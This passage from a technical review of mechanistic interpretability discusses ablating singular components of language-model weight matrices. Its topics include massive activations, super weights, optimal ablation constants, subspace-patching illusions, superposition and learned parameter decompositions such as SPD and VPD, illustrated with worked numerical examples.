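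When Sun and colleagues set these four values to zero at one layer, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69 to 37 percent and perplexity became too large for the computer to represent. Zeroing four values of ordinary size did no harm, and neither did setting the four large ones to their averages, which left perplexity at 5.47. The large values mark the attention sinks described earlier. Because they are nearly constant, setting them to their averages barely changes them, whereas zeroing them disrupts the sinks.

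Not every model is this fragile. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models, with these results for perplexity on WikiText:

| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
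| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse, so an experimenter has to test for it in each new model.

Singular components can directly affect massive activations. Wang et al. (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, report that the top right singular vector of a matrix approximating a whole module triggers very long vectors at some tokens. That matrix is not one of the module's weight matrices, but removing a top component from a weight matrix in the right layer could still plausibly stop the long vector from forming and break the model on every task. This may explain some of the damage from removing top bands. One test is to restore the component's normal output only at the few tokens that carry massive activations. If most of the damage disappears, the component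 matters mainly because it helps create the massive activations.

In some models the dependence comes from a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one entry of an early W_down matrix in Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 70 to 35 percent, and perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger, lowered accuracy by only about one point and raised perplexity to 6.08. The super weight produces a massive activation because it multiplies an unusually large input value.

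Restoring the massive activation while leaving the weight at zero recovered only about 42 percent of the lost accuracy. The weight must therefore act in other ways, perhaps by affecting other tokens. This also limits the restoration test for singular components, because damage that remains after restoring a few tokens may still be general damage.

A super weight is spread over many singular components. The entry in row j and column k of W is

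Wⱼₖ = Σ σᵢ uᵢⱼ vᵢₖ,

where uᵢⱼ is the j-th entry of the i-th write direction and vᵢₖ is the k-th entry of its read direction. If a component has a singular value of 10 and these entries are 0.4 and 0.3, it supplies 1.2 of the super weight. If the whole weight is 2, removing the component takes away 60 percent of it. Calculating this share for every component takes little time and identifies removals that are likely to cause a collapse for this reason.

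Size alone doesn't identify super weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the entries that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models and confirmed that the models collapsed. In five other models, they zeroed entries chosen by magnitude and found no measurable effect. In the small open model OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 text samples, so a few inputs are enough to locate the main candidates.

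Testing unrelated tasks is the usual check for general damage, but raw scores can make a collapse look selective. In Llama-7B, removing the super weight lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, from 74 percent to below 1. On WinoGrande, where it chooses between two answers, accuracy fell only from 70 to 56 percent. Guessing gives 50 percent on WinoGrande, so the model lost about 70 percent of its margin over chance there as well. The gap between the two drops therefore doesn't show that the weight specialises in recalling words. The same thing happened in OLMo-7B, where perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024 while accuracy on a four-choice test fell only from 73 to 61 percent. Perplexity on ordinary text is the safer measure of general damage because chance performance doesn't limit how far it can worsen.

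### Choosing what to put in place of the component

An edit can also do damage by producing a state that the later layers never received in training. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a part's output can hurt performance. *Deletion* removes information about the input that the model was using. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information, which may suggest a different input or contradict the rest of the state in a way that no real input does. A test of importance should measure only deletion, so any damage from spoofing inflates the measured importance.

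One remedy is to replace the removed part's output with the constant that harms the predictions least on average. Because the constant is the same for every input, the replacement removes all the information that the output carried about the input. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less harm on average. For instance, the expected harm from a randomly drawn replacement is an average of the harm from many constants, so it can't be lower than the harm from the best one.

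Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 Small's heads and MLPs, using the indirect-object task. For the median component, substituting the best constant had 11 percent of the effect of substituting zero, 18 percent of the effect of substituting a value from another random prompt, and 33 percent of the effect of substituting the mean. Li and Janson interpret this to mean that most of what the usual methods measured was spoofing. The choice of method also changed how the components ranked. Ranks from swapping in a prompt with different names had a correlation of 0.91 with ranks from the best constant, but only 0.59 with ranks from zeroing.

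For a singular component, the best constant is easy to find because it is a single number. Let cₙ = v · xₙ be the component's input on example n, and let hₙ measure how sensitive the prediction is to a change along its write direction. Putting a constant a in place of cₙ costs, to second order, an average of ½σ²hₙ(cₙ − a)². Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

a = Σ hₙcₙ / Σ hₙ,

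an average in which sensitive examples count more. If all examples are equally sensitive, the best constant is the ordinary mean.

Suppose the input is 0 with sensitivity 0.1 on nine examples out of ten, and 5 with sensitivity 1 on the tenth. The mean input is 0.5 and the best constant is 2.63. In units of ½σ², the average measured effect is 2.50 for zeroing, 2.48 for substituting a value from a random example, 2.05 for using the mean and 1.18 for using the best constant. All four edits delete the same information, but only the figure for the best constant is free of avoidable spoofing.

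The gain for singular components will probably be smaller than in Li and Janson's experiment, where each head or MLP had hundreds of numbers to adjust. The constant can also overcorrect. If 90 percent of the test prompts have the answer "she", the best constant may push the model towards "she" and hide the component's real contribution. Balanced prompts and a separate set for fitting the constant help prevent this.

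No single replacement method does the least damage in every case. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama replaced a random half of the values that attention heads compute just before W_O. In Mistral 7B, the loss on ordinary text rose from 1.89 to 2.49 with zeros, 2.43 with means and 2.35 with each value's most common level. In an image model, the choice among these three made no significant difference. Resampling, which uses values from other inputs, did far more damage in Mistral, raising the loss to between 4.5 and 5.9, but those inputs were random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. Li and Janson resampled from normal prompts and found that zeroing did more damage. Because the damage from resampling can depend on where the samples come from, a paper that uses it should state the source.

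The choice of replacement also matters when researchers keep a few components and remove all the others. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zeroing is so disruptive that more components must be kept to preserve the model's performance. A claim such as "3 percent of the components are enough" therefore depends on what replaces the other 97 percent.

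To test whether the model depends on variation in a singular component or only on its average contribution, an experimenter can replace the component's input with a constant, sweep that constant across the input's normal range, and plot the loss. If the loss is high at every value, the model depends on the variation. If the loss is high at zero but close to normal near the mean, the model mostly depends on a constant contribution.

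### Effects through a dormant path

An intervention can take effect through a path that is dormant in the intact model. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this problem for subspace patching, which replaces the part of an activation along a chosen direction with the corresponding part from another prompt.

Suppose a state has two coordinates, p and q. p is 1 on prompts about men and −1 on prompts about women, but later layers ignore it. q is always 0 in normal use, although later layers would multiply it by 4 and add the result to the logit of "he" over "she". Some other pathway determines the model's pronouns. We patch along the diagonal direction d = (1, 1)/√2, from a prompt about a woman into one about a man. The man's state is (1, 0) and the woman's is (−1, 0), so the patch adds (−1, −1) and produces (0, −1). The logit difference moves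 by 4 towards "she". The experiment looks like a success, yet neither coordinate carries gender to the output in the intact model. The effect arises because the difference in p, which later layers ignore, causes the patch to change q from its normal value of 0.

Plain deletion has the same fault and is just as misleading as patching, although its effect is half as large. Deleting the diagonal direction from the man's state subtracts (0.5, 0.5) and leaves (0.5, −0.5), which moves the logit difference by 2 towards "she". On a prompt about a woman, the deletion moves it by 2 towards "he".

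Removing a singular component can give a misleading result in this way if another component normally cancels part of its output. Suppose the state (1, 0) is the sum of two components' outputs, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Their contributions to q cancel, leaving it at zero. Removing the first component shifts the logit difference by 2 towards "she", and removing the second shifts it by 2 towards "he". Both results correctly describe the effect of the removal, but a researcher who tested only the first component would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model uses it to choose pronouns.

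This should happen less often with singular components than with a trained direction, because training searches for whatever direction changes the output most, including ones like the diagonal. The decomposition doesn't search for effects, but testing hundreds of components and keeping the most effective ones brings back some of the risk. One way to detect the fault is to remove both components together, which has no effect in the example because it takes the state to (0, 0). Another is to record q in the intact model. In the example, q doesn't vary with gender, so it can't be how the model distinguishes men from women.

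Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions, so a test based on the definition may reject explanations that Makelov, Lange and Nanda accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how the experimenters trained and evaluated their directions.

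A disconnected part alone isn't evidence of an illusion. Suppose the state in the example is instead (0.6, 0.8) for men and (−0.6, −0.8) for women, and later layers still ignore p. The direction (0.6, 0.8) now has a disconnected part, but q carries gender, so patching or deleting along this direction uses a path that the model normally uses. Most real directions will contain something that the next layer ignores, so the test for an illusion is whether the part that changes the output also varies with the feature in the intact model.

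### Finding a component and editing it

Researchers often support a claim about where a model stores a fact by editing that place and checking that the model's answer changes. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) argue that a successful edit on its own doesn't show whether edits work better where the localisation is stronger, whether the edited part has to change to produce the new behaviour, or whether it is the best part to edit. They compared localisation results with editing results and found that editing could work at least as well in layers other than those the localisation method picked out.

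Removing singular vectors from a weight matrix tests whether the model's present answer depends on what the matrix already does, whereas editing the matrix tests whether new content in it could produce a different answer. Suppose a component in layer 5 retrieves "Paris" when the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower. An engineer could make the model answer "Rome" by changing layer 5, or by leaving layer 5 alone and adding a component in layer 12 that reads the Eiffel Tower direction and writes strongly towards "Rome". The edit in layer 12 would succeed even if that layer had played no part in the original answer.

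Changing a singular component can give a model a new answer even if the component did not store the old one. To support the claim that it did, an experimenter can make edits of the same size to components in other layers and see whether they work less well. The experimenter also needs to remove the component from the unedited model, because only that tests whether the original answer depended on it.

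A part that the model can't do without may also be a poor place for new learning. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights in OLMo-1B and froze the rest. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 61 to 26 percent, about the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the W_down matrices instead raised accuracy from 61 to 64 percent. The paper calls all 4,096 weights super weights, but Yu and colleagues had listed only two in this model. The result is therefore mainly about large weights. It still shows that when the aim is to change the model, choosing weights that seem important can work worse than choosing them at random.

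## Whether singular vectors are the right units to remove

A removal experiment with perfect controls can still mislead if the deleted component isn't a unit that the network uses. SVD always returns directions at right angles to each other, and never more of them than the rank of the matrix. A network's features (properties of the input, each with its own direction) don't have to meet either constraint. The network may represent more features than the residual stream has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which interpretability researchers call superposition. This works because only a few features are present in any one input, so the overlapping directions seldom interfere much with each other.

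### Two overlapping features

Suppose a matrix detects two features and reports each at its own output coordinate. Their directions f₁ and f₂ have length one and are 60 degrees apart, so f₁ · f₂ = 0.5. The matrix is

W = e₁f₁ᵀ + e₂f₂ᵀ,

where e₁ and e₂ are the two output coordinates. For the input f₁ the output is (1, 0.5), a correct signal at the first coordinate and a false one, half as strong, at the second.

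The read directions of W's singular components lie along the sum f₁ + f₂ and the difference f₁ − f₂, with singular values of 1.22 and 0.71. Here is what removing each one does, compared with removing the part that detects the first feature:

| Edit | Output for f₁ | Output for f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) |
| Remove the top singular component | (0.25, −0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25) |
| Remove the bottom singular component | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) |
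| Remove e₁f₁ᵀ | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) |

Removing the top component weakens both signals, and removing the bottom one makes the two inputs indistinguishable. Each removal damages both features equally. Only the last edit eliminates the first output and leaves the second unchanged.

Which singular component looks important depends on the next layer. If that layer compares the two outputs, removing the top component doesn't change the result, because the correct output is still larger by 0.5. If the layer responds to any output above 0.6, removing the top component stops it from responding at all, and removing the bottom one makes it detect both features for either input.

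SVD also returns too few parts when a model has more features than dimensions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) discusses a toy model from 2022 that compresses five features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. The five columns of its weight matrix form a regular pentagon, and the model uses a column only when the corresponding feature is present. The natural parts are therefore five rank-one matrices, one per column. SVD can't find them because it returns at most two. Those two aren't unique either, because the regular pentagon makes the two singular values equal.

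### When singular vectors align with features

The residual stream may hold far more features than it has dimensions, but a single matrix may respond to only a few of them. Franco and colleagues argue that when this is so, the singular vectors of an attention head's W_QᵀW_K can line up with the features the head responds to. Their theorem for one pair of features, described earlier, predicts exact alignment if the features are spread evenly over all directions.

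They tested this in a toy model that learns its features and attention weights together. It had 20 features in 10 dimensions, and one head had to attend whenever the current token contained one particular feature and an earlier token contained another. Without the head, the features settled into ten pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. With the head, W_QᵀW_K developed a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along the two chosen features. Those features also became orthogonal to all the others, which reduces interference when the model reconstructs its input.

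Features also aligned with singular vectors when the head attended to many pairs. In a model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head attended to 20 pairs, and all 40 of their features aligned. A smaller run with four pairs showed how this happens during training. The pair with the greatest effect on attention aligned first, then the features of the next pair shifted to reduce their overlap with it, and the process repeated for the remaining pairs in order of effect.

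The setup favoured alignment in two ways. First, the researchers gave each of the 20 pairs a different target score, from 26 down to 7, which helps keep the singular values apart and the singular vectors well defined. Second, 40 features fit at right angles in 50 dimensions, but in a real model many heads share the same space. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and a width of 768, so if each head needed ten features of its own, those 1,440 features couldn't all be at right angles. Franco and colleagues studied one head at a time and leave open what happens with many. When they gave a toy head more features than it had dimensions, some features began to share singular vectors, though most singular vectors still aligned with a feature.

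Real features are also unlikely to be evenly spread. Franco and colleagues estimated the unevenness in GPT-2 from the directions found by sparse autoencoders, then froze the toy model's features at similar levels of unevenness. Even near the highest level, the average cosine between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75. A cosine of 0.75 is high enough to recognise a feature, but removing the singular component at that cosine blocks only 56 percent of the feature's squared length. Correcting for the unevenness improved the match considerably, but the corrected direction is no longer a singular vector, so zeroing a singular value doesn't remove it.

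### Indirect evidence in language models

In a language model nobody knows the true features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If a head attends to a token because of a few aligned features, then only a few singular components should account for that token's advantage in attention score over the other tokens. They measured how concentrated the components' contributions c are with

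S = (average of |c|)² / average of c².

Ten equal contributions give S = 1, and a single nonzero one among ten gives S = 0.1.

In Pythia-160M, S fell during training for the heads that take part in the indirect-object task. The largest contributions often came from components with some of the smallest singular values. When the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the contributions were no longer concentrated in a few components, so a few dominant singular values can't explain the concentration. One to four components were typically enough to reach the token's whole advantage, and the number was also small for most of the heads they examined in GPT-2.

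That last count can make the computation look simpler than it is when some contributions are negative. Suppose four components contribute 5, 4, −3 and −3, for a total of 3. The first alone exceeds the total, so the count is one, even though removing any of the four would change the score a lot. S doesn't have this problem, and its value here, 0.95, correctly indicates that the contributions are spread out.

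The concentration is good evidence that singular vectors are better axes than random ones for describing these heads, but weaker evidence that each vector matches one feature. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some vectors may follow directions that many features share, and some heads showed no strong concentration. The theory also covers only W_QᵀW_K, so it is no reason to expect alignment in the MLP matrices, where many of the truncation and band-removal experiments had their largest effects.

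### Learning the parts instead of computing them

Another response to superposition is to drop SVD and learn the parts. Parameter decomposition writes a weight matrix as

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ,

as SVD does, but the directions may overlap and there may be more parts than the rank of the matrix. Infinitely many such sums exist, so training has to select one. The usual criteria are that the parts add up to the original weights, that each part is simple, and that the model needs as few of them as possible on any one input. The last criterion is the main difference from SVD, which ignores the inputs. In the 60-degree example it would favour e₁f₁ᵀ and e₂f₂ᵀ, because an input with only one feature mostly needs just one of them, whereas it needs both singular components.

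Applying this criterion requires determining which parts matter on each input. Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), estimates each part's importance from gradients, keeps only the parts with the highest estimates, and trains them to reproduce the original output. Each part can span the whole network, so APD takes a lot of compute. The experimenter also has to guess how many parts matter on an input.

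Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, define importance by removal instead. Their method, SPD, uses rank-one parts of single matrices and trains a small network to predict an importance g between 0 and 1 for each part on each input. It then multiplies the part by

m = g + (1 − g) r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 may end up at any strength. Training penalises both changes in the output and high values of g. A part therefore counts as unimportant only if the model can do without it, wholly or partly, in random combination with other removals.

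This is stricter than deleting all the supposedly unimportant parts at once. Deleting two parts that cancel each other has no effect, but deleting only one of them does, so both should count as important. Random removals may rarely hit the most damaging combinations in a large model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore also search for the strengths that damage the output most and train against those in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They call this version VPD and liken it to an SVD that has more parts than the matrix's rank and whose parts reflect their effects later in the network.

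ASPD, the method in *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026), learns a list of features in the residual stream and pairs each with one part of the weight matrix. A part is switched on only when its feature is active, and the active parts have to reproduce the matrix's output rather than the model's final prediction. Matching the matrix's output makes training easier in deep models, but a part can count as active even if later layers don't use what it writes. The training also doesn't require the parts to add up to W, so subtracting a learned part from W may introduce something new instead of deleting something that was there.

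### Tests with known mechanisms

The toy model of superposition provides a check because its natural parts are known. For each column of the weight matrix, the researchers found the learned part that matched it best, then averaged the cosines and the ratios of the lengths. A perfect score is 1 on both:

| Features and dimensions | Method | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 2 | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
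| 5 in 2 | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 in 10 | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 in 10 | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Both methods find the right directions, and SPD also gets the lengths nearly right. SVD would have returned at most 2 parts for the first model and 10 for the second.

Another toy model computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. SPD split the MLP's input matrix into 100 parts, one per function, although the matrix has a rank of at most 50. For the output matrix, APD found about 100 parts, while SPD found 50 that were active together on nearly every input, which suggests a single 50-dimensional mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues were originally unsure which answer was right, but now think APD's was wrong because of a poorly chosen setting. The "known" mechanism of this matrix was therefore inferred partly from the decomposition being tested. If SPD is right, the singular vectors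 are as good a set of 50 directions as any other.

When the researchers divided the 50 neurons between two layers, SPD found that the output mechanism spanned both. Removing a component from one of the two matrices would therefore test only part of the mechanism.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, which extends SPD to transformers, makes the most direct comparison with SVD. The test model has two attention layers with one head each. Its task is to find an earlier copy of the current token and repeat the token that followed it. SPD recovered the expected two-step mechanism with 16 parts, 11 of them in the second layer's value matrix, which must carry the token's identity. SPD needed fewer parts to match the model's output than a greedy low-rank approximation based on SVD did.

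This result favours learned parts, but it comes from one small model, and the comparison may be uneven. A low-rank approximation keeps the same components for every input, while SPD can use different parts for each one, which may explain some of its advantage. The decomposition's final predictions were almost identical to the original model's, but its attention pattern in the first layer did not match as well, with a KL divergence of 0.385 compared with 0.002 in the second layer.

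### Learned parts in language models

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* also applied SPD to GPT-2 Small, using just two sentences, about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and Tiger Woods playing golf. To suppress a learned part in the original matrix, its researchers scaled the part's directions to length one, û and v̂, and subtracted

(ûᵀWv̂) ûv̂ᵀ.

If û and v̂ are a matching pair of singular vectors, the number in brackets is their singular value, and the formula removes that singular component in the ordinary way. The formula also extends the removal test to any other pair of directions.

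Suppressing one part of the first MLP, active at "Woods", made "golf" much less likely. For "basketball", the largest effect required suppressing two parts, one active at "obe" (the end of "Kobe") and one at "Bryant". The edits hardly affected unrelated examples. The edited model still output Tiger Woods when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit removed the link from athlete to sport but not the reverse. Because the parts came from so few sentences, they may not be the ones SPD would find on ordinary text.

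VPD has been tried on a whole small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It could use up to 38,912 parts across the model's 24 matrices, but only about 10,000 remained in use, with an average of 205 active at each token. SVD would return up to 18,432 components for the same matrices, more than VPD used, so the objection that SVD returns too few parts is weak for this model overall, although single matrices might still need more. The objection that the true parts overlap still applies. Many of the attention parts also spanned several heads, and a separate SVD of each head would split them.

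VPD's parts are not yet a reliable standard for judging singular vectors. Keeping only the parts with nonzero importance raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. A search for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant parts produced a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160, so some of those parts matter together. Bushnaq and colleagues note that complete robustness to such a search may not be desirable. They also saw signs that some parts had two unrelated functions, depending on whether the input pointed along the read direction or against it. Singular components can have the same problem, as the word lists with opposite themes suggest.

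Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD, but not with SVD, on one matrix in each of three larger models. A language model was given four texts in which the same part was active and one in which a different part was active, and had to pick the odd one out. In Qwen3-8B, it picked correctly 57 percent of the time for ASPD and 22 percent for VPD, where chance is 20 percent. Removing the ASPD parts tied to a chosen output feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing the same number of random parts. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9. These results suggest that VPD does not yet work well in large models, at least as Cao and colleagues trained it.

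ASPD was also tested on the indirect-object mechanism in GPT-2 Small, where it found parts matching the known roles of several heads. One of these heads normally makes later heads ignore the repeated name, and removing one query part and one key part from it greatly weakened its characteristic attention pattern. This is a useful check, but the researchers knew where to look because earlier work had already identified the heads. Comparing this edit with removing the head's most relevant singular component would show whether learning the parts had made the test more precise.

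### Weights that exist because of crowding

Even with the right features, some connections between them may have no function. In the 60-degree example, f₁ produces a false signal of 0.5 at the second output only because the two directions overlap. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such connections in a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of width 256. They calculated the direct weight from each token or feature to every other, including from each input token to each output token.

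The token "IN" had its largest direct weight to "utions", a token that never followed it in the training data. This connection increased the loss whenever it affected the prediction, but it did little harm because other paths through the model usually outweighed it. Such connections are likely to arise by chance when many directions share a space. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.06, but the closest of 4,096 random directions to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.2 with it.

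Turner and colleagues scored each weight on *effectiveness* and *helpfulness*. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing the weight changes the prediction, measured with the same probability-weighted variance as Xu's Fisher term. Helpfulness is how much removing it raises the loss. Large weights could be helpful, harmful or irrelevant. Deleting the least effective 70 percent of weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. But about 48 percent of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, so most of the remaining complexity isn't interference.

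Removing a singular component can't delete one interference weight and leave the rest alone. If a matrix W connects a feature with direction f to an output with direction w, the connection is

wᵀWf = Σ σᵢ (w · uᵢ)(vᵢ · f),

and every component contributes to every such connection unless one of the dot products is zero. In the 60-degree example, the top component adds 0.75 to the false signal and the bottom one subtracts 0.25. Removing the bottom component therefore raises the false signal from 0.5 to 0.75.

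If removing a component lowers the loss, the component may have been causing interference rather than storing wrong information. Word lists need similar caution, because a token can rank near the top just by happening to overlap with the write direction. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between the parts that APD and VPD learn, so switching to either method wouldn't avoid it.

### Reading a result when the true unit spans many components

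Suppose a matrix detects a feature d and writes an answer along e, raising the answer's logit by 4. If 100 singular components contribute equally to this increase, removing any one of them lowers the logit by 0.04. With some measurement noise, an experimenter could easily get 100 null results and conclude that the matrix plays no part, even though it supplies the whole answer. A null result for one component is therefore evidence that the component is unimportant, but hardly any evidence that the matrix or the feature is unimportant.

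Removing all 100 eliminates the response, but it also deletes 100 input directions. In a matrix of width 1,000, an unrelated feature would lose 10 percent of its squared length on average. If d and e are known, subtracting (eᵀWd)edᵀ removes the same response with a rank-one edit and doesn't change the output for any input orthogonal to d. The result then depends on having found the right directions, so it is subject to the same uncertainties as probes and learned parts.

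A positive result shows that removing the component changes the behaviour, but not that the component is the unit responsible. In the 60-degree example, an experimenter who used only prompts containing f₁ would see clear damage from removing the bottom component and might call it the f₁ component, even though prompts containing f₂ would show equal damage. If the damage stays confined to one feature, even when the experimenter tests others with overlapping directions, the component probably lies close to that feature.

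Removing a band of components is less sensitive to the choice of units. If a feature's read direction lies entirely within the span of the band's right singular vectors, removing the band deletes the feature however SVD divides the band into components. Before testing single components, an experimenter with candidate directions d and e can calculate each component's contribution σᵢ(e · uᵢ)(vᵢ · d) to the response. If one component supplies most of the total and the others don't largely cancel each other, removing that component is a reasonable test of the feature. If dozens of components contribute, the rank-one edit along d and e is a better test.
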